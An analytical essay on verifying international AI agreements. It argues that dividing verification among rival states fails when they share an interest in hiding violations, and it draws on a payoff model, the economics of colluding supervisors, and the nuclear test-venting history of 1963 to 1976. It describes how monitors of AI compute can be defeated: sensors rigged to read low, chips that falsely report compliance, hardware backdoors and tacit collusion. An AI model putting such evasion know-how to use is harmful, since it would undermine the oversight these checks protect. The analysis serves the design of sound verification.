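# When the parties that verify an AI treaty share an interest in cheating

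## Why verification would be divided among rivals

Verifying an international agreement means finding out whether the other parties are keeping the rules. Governments have used inspectors, instruments and spies to do this for nuclear arms control since the Cold War, and researchers are now trying to design an equivalent for artificial intelligence. Governments may soon need one. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Two months later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how that newer promise would work.

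Several of the designs assign different parts of verification to states that distrust one another, because a rival will often be glad to expose cheating. But two states can be enemies in most things and still both want a particular violation kept quiet, in which case this safeguard fails.

### What an AI agreement might limit

Researchers who study verification usually start from a list of plausible rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, includes several. Governments might have to test their most capable models regularly for abilities that threaten international security, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction. They might have to delay a model's wide release until tests show that its risks are manageable, or pause its development. Other rules cover public disclosure of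 models and restrictions on military ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines a ceiling on the computation used to train any one model, that is, to turn raw data into a working model. The amount of computation is only a rough proxy for danger, but two governments can at least agree on a specific number of operations.

Whatever the rule, the checker mostly has to learn which models, data and code ran on the chips. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track algorithms, which fit on a memory stick.

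### Why states want proof, and why they distrust each other's equipment

A state that keeps such a rule while its rival breaks it slows its own industry for little or no benefit. It may even suffer the accident it was trying to prevent, since a dangerous system built carelessly abroad can do damage everywhere. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, yet each has reason to cheat whatever the other does. Reliable checking changes these incentives, because a government can then make its own restraint depend on seeing the same from its rival.

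Satellites can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing. So the inspecting state needs equipment inside the buildings of the host, the state or company whose data centres it is checking. This raises the awkward question of who makes that equipment.

A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers of material. Harack and colleagues know of no way to map one without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. A suspicious government could grind down fifty of its rival's chips, find them all clean, and still not know whether the fifty-first contains a backdoor, a hidden function that the maker can use later. The inspected state has reason to be suspicious too, because a sensor that inspectors attach to its server racks might be a listening device or a means of sabotage.

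Commercial security features are of limited help. The most relevant is confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data while revealing only the result. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) judges it probably good enough for commercial models, but warns that its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by great powers. Baker and colleagues cite a supporting figure from Intel, which counted 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and its competitor AMD.

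Both research groups therefore see promise in moving much of the checking into separate, simpler devices that each side can take apart.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues split verification into four checks: whether the host's declared computing happened as declared, whether the resulting models obeyed the rules, whether any known data centre did undeclared work, and whether the host has other data centres it has not mentioned. They find six "layers", each a family of similar methods with one method for each check, so that a complete layer could verify compliance by itself.

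One layer sits inside the AI chips. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software, which can then sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a given model. This layer gives the most direct view of the computation, but the same chip both does the work and certifies it, and the state doing the checking may distrust the chip's manufacturer. Manufacturers also usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. By the paper's estimate, replacing four million flawed chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

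Two layers use devices outside the chip. One uses network taps, which log a random sample of the data travelling between chips. Software then compares the sample with what the declared work should have produced. FlexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) are similar, but they are secure processors that sit beside AI chips and prove what the chips did, or restrict what they can do. The other layer uses analog sensors, which are cruder and measure things like power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. The checker re-runs random pieces of the declared work on chips it trusts, estimates how much power all of the declared work should have taken, and sees whether the actual power use was higher. A violation can go undetected if it is small enough to fall within the estimate's margin of error.

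The remaining three layers depend largely on people. Whistleblower programmes give staff regular contact with inspectors, and perhaps money for reporting violations. Interviews target staff who would rather keep quiet, in the hope that their accounts will conflict. National intelligence agencies can work without the host's permission, using intercepted signals and hacking as well as human sources. All three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group silent. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. A careful violator would use far fewer people, and vet and monitor them, which the automation of AI engineering makes easier. Still, governments could set up these layers at short notice, whereas the chip, tap and sensor layers need considerable research before anyone should rely on them.

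Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent" because each gives a separate assurance and has its own weak points, so a trick that defeats one need not defeat the next. For example, hacking a chip does not alter a power meter, and rigging the meter does not stop an engineer from talking. The layers are not fully independent, because all the technical ones share some hardware security problems, and chips that refuse to run forbidden work help only after someone has tracked down the chip factories and perhaps the older data centres by other means.

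This kind of independence makes cheating much less likely to go undetected. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another, so the chance of getting past both is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%. They point out that the multiplication is valid only if the two mechanisms fail independently of each other.

### Giving the layers to rivals

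Somebody has to build, run and read each layer. Baker and colleagues put the choice of who does this outside their scope, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a later survey of verification methods, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The choice matters even when the evidence is purely mathematical. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues, in its discussion of agreements between states, that a signed certificate from a chip is only as useful as the authority that verifies it.

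Adversarial separation is the natural answer: different layers of verification go to parties that distrust one another, so that no single party can falsify the whole result. Harack and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement for network equipment. If no device exists that both sides trust, the parties could install two independently designed devices, each producing a cryptographic fingerprint of the same traffic. Adding a third device from a credible outsider would allow an automatic alarm whenever the fingerprints disagree.

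A single layer can be divided in the same way. For example, state A could supply the power sensors for data centres in both countries, while state B supplies the chips that read the sensors and check whether power use matches the declared work. Both states would receive the raw readings, and each would be allowed to remove and examine a random sample of the other's installed devices.

Neither state can cheat alone. If B trains a forbidden model at home, it can program its chips to report that all is well, but A supplied the sensors and can redo the calculation from its own copy of the readings. If A wants to cheat, it can build sensors that read low. B's chips may well accept the false numbers, so B relies on its right to take the sensors apart. This can work because a power sensor, unlike an AI chip, can be simple enough to check that way.

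But suppose A and B each want to train a forbidden model. A builds sensors that read low, and B does not open them to check. B's chips falsely report compliance, and A does not recheck the calculation. The two states can do this without communicating, and the treaty's records will list both as compliant.

### Two kinds of independence

The engineering in that last case still worked. The sensors and the chips came from separate factories and shared no flaw, and a fault in one would not have spread to the other. The layers were therefore technically independent, but they had lost independence of interest, which exists when at least one of the parties holding the layers would not gain from keeping quiet about a violation.

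The 1% in the worked example is only the chance that both instruments miss a violation. It does not include the chance that an official sees the violation and suppresses the finding. If there is a 10% chance that the holders of both mechanisms would rather say nothing, the violation has at least a 10% chance of going unreported, however good the instruments are.

Baker and colleagues rely on independence of interest at least twice without naming it. They suggest that a country with weak intelligence services might trust the United States to watch China, "because doing so would be in U.S. interests", and trust China to watch the United States for the same reason. This is quite convincing for a violation that threatens American security, but much less so for one that Washington finds useful or would like to commit itself. In a footnote on hardware, they also propose running computations on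 devices from different suppliers to detect "uncoordinated" backdoors, but suppliers who coordinate would pass that test.

A shared interest in cheating can also undermine the layers of verification that depend on people. An engineer with a conscience does not share her government's interests, and she may want to report a violation even if every treaty partner would rather hide it. But if the bodies that run the whistleblower programmes would all prefer not to know, they won't act on her report. A journalist might take it up, but a government can deny a newspaper story more easily than an inspector's finding.

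### The exposure condition

Dividing verification among rivals protects an agreement only when the exposure condition holds, meaning that at least one rival responsible for a layer of verification can see the violation, gains more from reporting it than from staying silent, and can make the report heard.

Most of the technical research concerns the ability to detect violations. Whether a party with evidence of a violation gains from reporting it is a political question. A simple model can express this as a comparison of payoffs, and the answer may differ between violations. Hostility between states does not guarantee that they will report each other. Harack and colleagues note that a state may keep quiet about a rival's violation because publishing the evidence would reveal how its spies obtained it.

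Even if inspectors report a violation accurately, the governments that receive the report may not want to act on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, checks nuclear sites and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that correction then depends on the political will of states whose interests may diverge from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

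The condition can fail in three ways even when every instrument works. One is tacit tolerance, in which two or more parties, like the states with the sensors and the chips, keep silent about each other's violations without an explicit agreement. Each may fear that a complaint would expose its own conduct.

Rivals can also act together against third states, countries that the agreement affects but that take no part in verifying it. Two great powers might both want fewer limits on military AI than the treaty sets, at the expense of smaller countries that cannot check for themselves. The country that left verification to Washington and Beijing is in this position, and would be the last to learn that they were cheating.

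The third failure is collusion, in which a host and its vendor coordinate to hide or excuse a violation. Because the United States and China are each wary of the other's hardware, a treaty might rely on a neutral vendor, meaning a supplier or auditor presented as independent of both. Such a firm is attractive because it has no stake in the rivalry, but it also lacks a rival's motive to expose violations. If the host chooses and pays the firm, the firm has a fairly strong motive not to expose them.

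## When a rival reports what it sees

A state that finds proof of its rival's cheating still has to decide whether to publish it. A small model of that decision shows how two hostile governments can both choose to stay silent.

### The reporting inequality

Suppose that states A and B each run a layer of verification inside the other's data centres, and that both are breaking the treaty. A's inspectors find proof of B's violation. Four quantities now matter to A:

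- *g*, the gain from its own cheating
- *h*, the harm it suffers from B's cheating
- *r*, the reward for reporting, such as credit with allies or sanctions on a competitor
- *s*, the cost of reporting, which could include a lost intelligence source or the collapse of the treaty

If A says nothing, both states carry on and A gets *g* − *h*. If A reports B, then B reports A in return and both have to stop. A gives up its gain, escapes the harm, and gets *r* − *s*. So A stays silent when

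*g* − *h* > *r* − *s*

The units are arbitrary, but a few numbers show how the choice changes.

| Situation | *g* | *h* | *r* | *s* | Value of silence | Value of reporting | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheats, B does moderate harm | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | Silent |
| A cheats, B does serious harm | 5 | 8 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −1 | Reports |
| A complies, B does moderate harm | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −1 | Reports |
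| A complies, B does slight harm | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | Silent |

When B does moderate harm, A reports it if A is complying and hides it if A is cheating too. With these values, A tolerates any harm below 6 if it is cheating, but only harm below 1 if it is complying. In the last row, A has nothing to hide but still lets the violation pass, because complaining would hurt it more than the violation does. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson have modelled a related choice to explain American silence about other states' nuclear weapons programmes.

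The weakest assumption here is that B always answers a report with one of its own. B may have no evidence against A, and then A can expose B and keep cheating. If B retaliates successfully with probability *q*, A loses only *qg* on average by reporting, and stays silent when *qg* − *h* > *r* − *s*. With the numbers in the first row, this becomes 5*q* − 3 > −1, so *q* must be above 0.4. This is a problem for adversarial separation, because giving each rival a good view of the other also makes retaliation more likely to succeed, which makes a cheating state more reluctant to report.

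Both states also have to prefer silence. If B's cheating harms A by 3 but A's cheating harms B by 8, B will report A, and tolerance will break down even if A was willing to overlook B's cheating. Tolerance is therefore most likely when the two states' violations harm each other about equally and only a little.

The sum does not include harm to anyone else. Suppose B's forbidden model does 50 units of damage to a small country, C. A's four numbers stay the same, so its choice does too. C's losses count only if A cares about C, perhaps as an ally, which raises *h*, or if somebody rewards A for reporting B, which raises *r*.

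### What silence does to detection

Take two independent layers that each catch 90% of violations. Both miss the same violation 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Now add a probability *c* that the holders of the two layers would tolerate the violation if they saw it. The chance that it goes unreported becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)(0.01)

With *c* = 0.1 this is 0.1 + 0.009, or 10.9%. A one-in-ten chance of tolerance has made the system almost eleven times worse.

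An engineer would naturally add a third layer. If it also catches 90% of violations, the instruments all miss only 0.1% of the time. But if its holder is part of the same understanding, the chance of an unreported violation falls only to 0.1 + (0.9)(0.001) = 10.09%, an improvement of less than one percentage point from a whole new family of sensors. Better detection shrinks only the second term, so the chance can't fall below *c*, however much equipment the parties to the understanding add.

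Suppose the original two layers stay in place and a holder outside the understanding adds a third that catches only half of all violations. This layer would be weak on its own, but it works just as well when the other holders are keeping quiet, so it halves the entire 10.9% chance that a violation goes undetected, to 5.45%.

That calculation assumes the outsider has its own view of the data centres. If it only reads numbers that A and B send it, they can send false ones. It must also be willing to report. If there is a 20% chance that it too would stay silent, its effective detection rate drops from 50% to 40%, and 6.54% of violations go unreported. This is worse than 5.45%, but still much better than adding a third excellent layer with a compromised holder.

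The danger may be greater than these figures suggest, because a government thinking about breaking a treaty will look for a violation that the other holders would rather not report, and for that violation *c* could be close to 1. Scher and Thiergart design their verification methods to resist states that might spend billions of dollars on defeating them, but a state whose inspectors want to keep quiet would not need to spend that money.

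We also have no good way to measure *c* in advance, because nobody can test a foreign ministry the way a laboratory can test a sensor, by planting a thousand fake violations and counting how many the sensor finds.

### How tolerance lasts without an agreement

Two states can keep quiet about each other's violations for years without ever discussing them. In the model so far, A decides only once and B answers immediately. Suppose instead that A faces the choice every year, and that B would need a year to substantiate its counter-accusation.

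If A reports now, it keeps its gain of 5 this year, avoids the harm of 3, and loses 1 by reporting, for a total of 4. After that, both states comply and A gets nothing further. If A stays silent, it gets 5 − 3 = 2 every year. Let *d* be the value A puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain today, so *d* = 0.9 means next year's gain is worth 90% as much. Permanent silence is then worth 2 / (1 − *d*), which is more than 4 whenever *d* is above 0.5.

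Most governments presumably care more than half as much about next year as about this one. But if the harm *h* rises from 3 to 4.5, they gain only 0.5 a year from silence, and *d* has to be above 0.875. A government that expects to lose office soon, or expects its rival to speak first, may not be that patient.

The same logic lets players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Neither betrays the other for a quick gain, because each would lose the benefits of future cooperation. Here the players are cooperating against the treaty. Each only has to see the other's violation, say nothing, and notice that the other has said nothing either. The evidence each holds deters the other from reporting, mainly as long as it stays unpublished.

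Equal cheating also reduces the harm to each state, because much of what a state fears from a rival's violation is falling behind. If A and B each secretly train a model with ten times the permitted computation, neither has gained on the other, so A's *h* includes only the remaining harms, such as the risk of an accident. This gives both states a reason to cheat by about the same amount. If B pulls ahead, A's *h* rises and eventually A reports. The arrangement can last as long as each state can see roughly how much the other is cheating, and a verification system provides that information.

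### Would a decisive breakthrough break the silence?

One objection is that advanced AI is too dangerous for governments to be this complacent. If a rival's secret project could give it permanent military superiority, *h* is enormous and any sane government would report it.

There is a good deal to this. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two blocs that have agreed to restrain AI development, each of which can keep the agreement or secretly break it. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Cheating first is worthwhile if

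(value of winning the race) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the first cheat wins) > 1

Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would put it near 1. They set the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe at 10%, based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A bloc would then need a 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) = 74% chance of winning before cheating made sense. Aarne and Petrie think reasonably quick detection would keep a bloc from reaching those odds.

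With the same numbers, if B cheats first and reaches a 74% chance of winning, A's expected value falls from 1 to 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.26, or about 0.35. A therefore loses roughly two-thirds of what the agreement was worth to it, and is very unlikely to ignore a loss that large.

Uncertainty also strengthens the objection, because A cannot know what B's secret training run will produce. A 5% chance that the run leads to a loss of 100 units would add 5 to *h*. In the earlier example, this would raise *h* from 3 to 8, and A would report instead of staying silent.

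But a government also loses more by reporting when the stakes are high. Aarne and Petrie assume that the discovery of cheating ends the agreement and starts an unrestricted race. They warn that if an agreement only verifies behaviour, without restricting the chips themselves, states could immediately switch large amounts of computing power to forbidden work. A government that expects its report to have these consequences has to include them in *s*. If *h* is 8 but *s* is 4 rather than 1, silence is worth −3 and reporting is worth −4, so A keeps quiet.

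A might also say nothing and start its own secret project. Aarne and Petrie's model doesn't include this option, because the agreement in it collapses once either bloc detects a violation. In practice, the treaty could remain formally in force while both states broke it.

A second difficulty is that a decisive lead might prevent the treaty from existing. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a US–China agreement to declare all large training runs in advance. He argues that such mutual warning is attractive if both states expect to keep developing AI, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the trailing state may well want warning, but the leader has no incentive to accept monitoring.

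Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful, and suggest that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join, particularly if its weaker rival offered concessions. But under their formula and default values, such a state would narrowly prefer to stay out, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is just above 1. It would join without concessions only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. The result also depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If that value rises from 1.5 to 2, the chance of winning above which a state gains from cheating falls from 74% to 56%.

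Finally, most rules that governments might write would not concern decisive breakthroughs. Skipping a required safety test or releasing a model two months early could matter a lot to the public while giving a rival little reason to complain. The objection is convincing for a one-sided attempt to win the race, but much weaker for violations that are small, that both sides commit, or whose victims live elsewhere.

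### What economists found about colluding supervisors

Companies and governments have the same trouble with their own inspectors, and economists have modeled it since at least the 1980s. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, starts with an employer, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor tests a sample and reports how many failed, while the employer sees only that the parts arrived.

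If the employer can observe every payment among the three, it can get honest reports cheaply by paying the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the worker's pay can depend on the report. But if the worker and supervisor can secretly pay each other, they do best by reporting few faults and splitting the worker's higher pay. In this deliberately extreme example, the employer learns nothing however much it pays, and might as well not hire a supervisor. Tirole notes that the employer does better if it later sees some evidence of quality, because the supervisor's pay can then depend on that evidence.

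The hidden payments are usually favours rather than cash, because cash is too easy to trace. Tirole cites studies of French workplaces in which foremen protected their workers and got less trouble from them in return. Defence contractors have given jobs to officials who dealt with them, and could always say they were hiring for talent. These understandings are easier to enforce when the people involved will deal with each other for a long time.

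Rival states that check each other can trade an even more convenient favour by keeping quiet in return. This takes almost no effort and leaves no payments to trace. Their relationship is also very long. Tirole's remedies include keeping relationships short by moving supervisors around or hiring consultants who will soon leave, but a treaty cannot rotate its great powers. He warns that outside auditors are not foolproof either, since someone has to watch them.

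Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting regulatory tasks and information among self-interested regulators can make a company's attempts to capture them less damaging. This works partly because neither regulator knows what the other has found. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, explain that the earlier model gives each regulator different information and puts a "Chinese wall" between them, which makes it harder for either to strike an efficient corrupt deal.

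To see why, suppose a regulator's silence is worth 10 to the company if the other regulator has found nothing, and 4 if the other has found something. A single regulator with all the information can demand up to 10 in the first case. A regulator who doesn't know what the other has found, and wants to be sure the company will accept, can ask for no more than 4. The government can then keep that regulator honest with a reward slightly above 4. Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making safe offers like this, which the company will accept whatever its circumstances.

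Hiriart and colleagues find a similar benefit in separating regulators in time. One inspects a dangerous business before any accident, and another investigates afterwards. Both can be corrupted, but the company and the first inspector know that the second may uncover both the negligence and the bribe. They can exchange favours only where a later investigation would not find them, which makes corruption more expensive. A single body doing both jobs could spread the bribes it took over more occasions and hide them more easily. The paper's example is Canadian aviation, where the transport department once wrote the safety rules, ran airports and investigated accidents. After complaints that the department was not independent, the government created a separate safety board to investigate accidents.

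These results support adversarial separation up to a point, but they assume a government above the regulators that can set rewards and penalties, and the United States and China have no such authority above them. In Hiriart and colleagues' model, each inspector expects the other to stay honest because the incentives for honesty are strong enough, which means that somebody has already made *r* larger than *s* in the reporting inequality.

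The separation of information is also hard to reproduce. Giving both states the same raw sensor readings protects against tampering, but each state then knows what the other knows and can work out how much the other's silence is worth. In Laffont and Martimort's model, collusion is difficult because the parties lack this knowledge.

*Reciprocal Supervision, Collusion and Organizational Design* (Laffont and Meleu, 1997) is a closer match to a two-state treaty. It considers two agents that supervise each other on behalf of a third party, and finds that better information between the two can leave the third party worse off. Sometimes the third party does better to abolish one of the supervisory roles or bring in an outside supervisor. It may even do best to allow the collusion, if preventing it would cost too much. The first finding is rather alarming for a country relying on the United States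 and China to check each other, since most verification research aims to give the two a clearer view of each other.

### How many colluders can a treaty withstand?

Cryptographers usually state how much collusion their systems can survive. For example, a bank can divide a secret key into five shares so that any three can reconstruct it. The mathematics guarantees that two dishonest holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key, but it doesn't show whether a third holder will join them.

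A treaty could include a similar statement for each type of violation. Its designers would list everyone who could see the violation and get a report heard, then find the smallest group whose silence would hide it. If A supplies the power sensors and B supplies the chips that read them, that group consists of A and B, and no one else could report the violation.

Something like this appears in Aarne and Petrie's work on FlexHEGs. In one version, the devices stop working unless they receive periodic software updates signed by several states. If those states cannot agree on a new version, somebody needs the power to extend the old one. If one signature is enough to do that, a state could publicly approve stricter software and then secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. Requiring two signatures out of three prevents any state from doing this alone, but lets two states refuse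 to sign and make demands of the third.

A number alone would also be misleading, because states are not interchangeable the way key-holders are. If five governments hold layers but four of them belong to two close alliances, there may be only three independent decisions about whether to report. The same five might also all expose an attempt to win the AI race but ignore a skipped safety test.

So the treaty's version of a collusion threshold would have to specify the violation and the parties. It might read: "An undeclared military training run in B stays hidden only if A, B and the outside inspectorate all keep silent." A government deciding whether to rely on the treaty could then ask what each of the three would gain from reporting the run. If the sentence listed only A and B, a third state would know that its protection depended entirely on those two not both wanting to hide the run.

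## Radioactive leaks from American and Soviet nuclear tests after 1963

For more than twenty years, the United States and the Soviet Union were in a situation much like the one the reporting inequality describes. A 1963 treaty forbade them to let radioactive debris from underground nuclear tests cross their borders. The Soviet Union broke this rule repeatedly, the United States almost certainly broke it too, and each could often detect the other's leaks. They complained to each other mostly in confidence and in careful language until the politics changed in the 1980s.

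### A rule with no minimum

In the autumn of 1961, the Soviet Union set off 30 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere within 60 days. The United States carried out about 40 in the Pacific the next year. Alarm about radioactive fallout helped produce the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which both countries and Britain signed in August 1963. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless they cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible (FAS, *Limited Test Ban Treaty*). The rule covers peaceful explosions as well as weapons tests, because outsiders cannot easily tell them apart.

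The treaty has no inspectors and no body that hears complaints. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* says that each side relied on its own means of detection. Seismometers could register a distant explosion, and air samples from outside the country could show whether it had leaked radioactive material. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), by a participant in later test-ban talks, reports that both countries went on testing intensively underground.

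An underground explosion "vents" when radioactive gas and dust escape to the surface. Engineers in the 1960s could make this less likely but could not rule it out. The treaty does not say how much debris abroad counts as a violation, and American officials were soon arguing about it. In 1964, Johnson's *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* set out the two positions for the White House. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made and tested the country's nuclear weapons, wanted to apply the legal principle of *de minimis*, under which the law ignores trifles. Debris would count as "present" abroad only if its concentration was more than a small fraction of the maximum in radiation-protection guides. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that nothing in the treaty excused small amounts.

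The commission had an interest in protecting Plowshare, a programme under which it hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Such explosions inevitably throw some debris into the air. Johnson did not settle the dispute, but he pointed out that the commission's interpretation could still serve as a rebuttal if Moscow accused the United States of a violation.

The United States may already have violated the treaty. On 13 March 1964 a small American device called Pike had vented in Nevada, and instruments detected debris a considerable distance from the test site. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Lyndon Johnson that some might have crossed into Mexico. He had no evidence that it had, or that the Mexican authorities could measure it. Mexico had the most reason to look for proof but may have lacked the instruments.

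### The Soviet test of January 1965

On 15 January 1965 the Soviet Union exploded a device of about 140 kilotons (equivalent to 140,000 tons of TNT) at its Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan. The explosion, now known as Chagan, was shallow because it was meant to dig a crater for a reservoir. American instruments detected the shock, and then substantial debris over Japan.

Senior officials met in Washington four days later. John McCone, the director of the CIA, considered the leak a violation. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the government to announce that it did not violate the treaty. Most of the others agreed with Seaborg about the law but thought it unwise to say so publicly. They also believed, wrongly, that the leak was an accident.

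They decided to go public because Japan would probably detect the debris and announce it anyway. That evening the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) told reporters that it had detected "a certain amount of venting", too little to expose anyone measurably, and that the State Department had asked Moscow for information. The statement mentioned the treaty but not Japan, and it did not accuse the Soviet Union of anything. Monitoring by a third country made it impractical for Washington to say nothing, but could not force it to call the leak a violation.

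Three days later, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, made a counter-accusation. He asked whether the United States had broken the treaty on 12 January, when it deliberately destroyed a small rocket reactor in Nevada in a safety experiment called Kiwi. According to *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a State Department collection of diplomatic documents, he denied that his question was connected to the American inquiry but remarked that both events might have been accidents. The reactor had released about 15,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, roughly equal to three and a half tons of TNT. The Americans answered that the release was far too slow to count as a nuclear explosion, but Dobrynin was not convinced.

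Moscow replied about its own test on 25 January. It admitted a leak but said the quantity was too small for any fallout to have landed outside Soviet territory. The Americans knew that debris had reached Japan. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had drafted a response that treated the debris as an indication of a violation and warned that a repetition would endanger the treaty.

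At a meeting that afternoon, Seaborg objected that such a note would seriously restrict American underground testing. His engineers still did not fully understand why Pike had leaked, and he could not rule out another leak. He had also spent lunch discussing Palanquin, a proposed 10-kiloton American explosion meant to dig a crater much as the Soviet one had. The officials dropped the immediate protest and instead issued a short press announcement that repeated the Soviet denial and added that the United States was still evaluating the facts.

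The clearest evidence of tolerance in the whole affair is that Seaborg had the debris as proof but still argued for restraint, because a strict standard would also bind the United States. In the model behind the inequality, the rival retaliates with evidence of its own. Here the accuser could lose its gain even if the rival had no evidence, because the accusation would commit the accuser to a rule it expected to break.

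Self-interest doesn't explain all of the restraint. Several officials had already concluded that the leak was not a violation, and the treaty's vague wording partly supported them. Members of Congress were less forgiving. When the CIA briefed Senator Bourke Hickenlooper in February, he called the test a deliberate violation (Warner, 1965, *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*). He was right that the Soviet engineers had meant to break the surface, but they may not have meant to send debris abroad.

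The State Department sent a confidential note in March. A month later the Soviet embassy complained about an American Plowshare explosion, and Seaborg suspected that Moscow was preparing to discuss the two countries' "mutual problems" with such projects. Their interests overlapped because both had excavation programmes that a strict debris rule would have made nearly impossible. The State Department's 1969 *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Dobrynin raised an American study of using nuclear explosions to build a harbour in Australia, and that the same meeting covered technical talks between the two governments on peaceful explosions.

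### Baneberry and a quiet word from Canada

The best-known American leak came from Baneberry, a weapons test of about 10 kilotons in Nevada on 18 December 1970. Three and a half minutes after the explosion, a crack opened in the desert and radioactive material escaped. The Environmental Protection Agency traced it as far as International Falls, Minnesota, on the Canadian border, and reported no health effects.

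Canada detected radioactivity on its side of the border. Keeny (1971), in *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau*, noted that the Canadians raised the matter orally and "in low key", saying they would neither protest formally nor treat the leak as a violation. Before then, only the Soviet government had officially approached Washington about American debris found abroad. The readings did not prove where the radioactivity came from, but the Canadians thought it was probably from the Baneberry test because it was fresh.

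The Soviet Union also complained orally, on 6 January, but did not claim to have detected any debris. Its restraint in this case therefore seems to reflect a lack of evidence more than tolerance. Canada's restraint is harder to classify, because its evidence was good but not conclusive, and a public quarrel with a close ally would presumably have harmed it more than a little radioactivity did.

The Atomic Energy Commission suspended testing in Nevada for at least two months while it investigated, after wide publicity at home but without any formal accusation from abroad. The pause was part of a longer effort to contain explosions better, and that effort made it easier for Washington to complain about Soviet leaks.

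### Confidential complaints, 1974–76

Over the next few years the two governments exchanged a series of notes, all of them confidential.

| Date of complaint | From | Tests in question | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1974 | United States | Two Soviet tests, September and October 1973 | "most regrettable" |
| January 1975 | United States | Two Soviet tests, August and November 1974 | "inconsistent with the terms" of the treaty |
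| December 1975 | United States | Three Soviet tests, August and October 1975 | "deeply concerned"; again "inconsistent" |
| April 1976 | Soviet Union | Two American tests, January and February 1976 | "radioactive products" outside the United States |

In *Telegram 57208 From the Department of State* (1974), the United States said that it had collected relatively large amounts of radioactive material outside the Soviet Union, and that such leaks continued "year after year". It also said that its own precautions had become much more effective. The following January, in *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State* (1975), it argued from experience that a careful government could keep the debris from its tests within its borders.

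The Americans took a harder tone as they worried less about their own leaks. The inequality predicts this, because a government that gains less from breaking a rule has less to lose by enforcing it. But the Americans still said "inconsistent" rather than "violation", and they did not publish their complaints. According to the State Department's *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State* (1975), they had raised 19 Soviet explosions before the three in the December complaint. When they told Moscow in June 1975 that its latest answer was not reassuring, the Soviet government replied that it had nothing to add.

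*Telegram 92577 From the Department of State* (1976) translates the Soviet note of April 1976, which denied any violation and then raised the American leaks. The note was carefully worded. It described the treaty as banning explosions that cause radioactive *osadki*, or fallout, beyond the border, but said that American tests had released radioactive *produkty*, or products. On this reading, a country could find radioactive material from a foreign test in its air without having found a breach, so Moscow could complain about American leaks and still defend its own. Yuli Vorontsov, the diplomat who delivered the note, told the Americans that both sides should be more careful about their explosions and their allegations.

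The telegrams contain no explanation of why the two governments kept all this private, but both linked the leaks to other negotiations. In July 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and in May 1976 they signed a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. Vorontsov hoped that "unfounded facts" would not interfere with such agreements, and Washington wrote that compliance would build the confidence these agreements needed. A public charge that Moscow was breaking the earlier test treaty would probably have made it harder to win support for the new ones.

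Moscow had another reason to keep the rule loose. By then it was more enthusiastic about nuclear excavation than Washington, and was considering using nuclear explosions to divert rivers. In a memorandum on the new talks, the State Department (1974) expected the Soviets to look for ways to legitimise an active programme despite the 1963 treaty's limits on venting.

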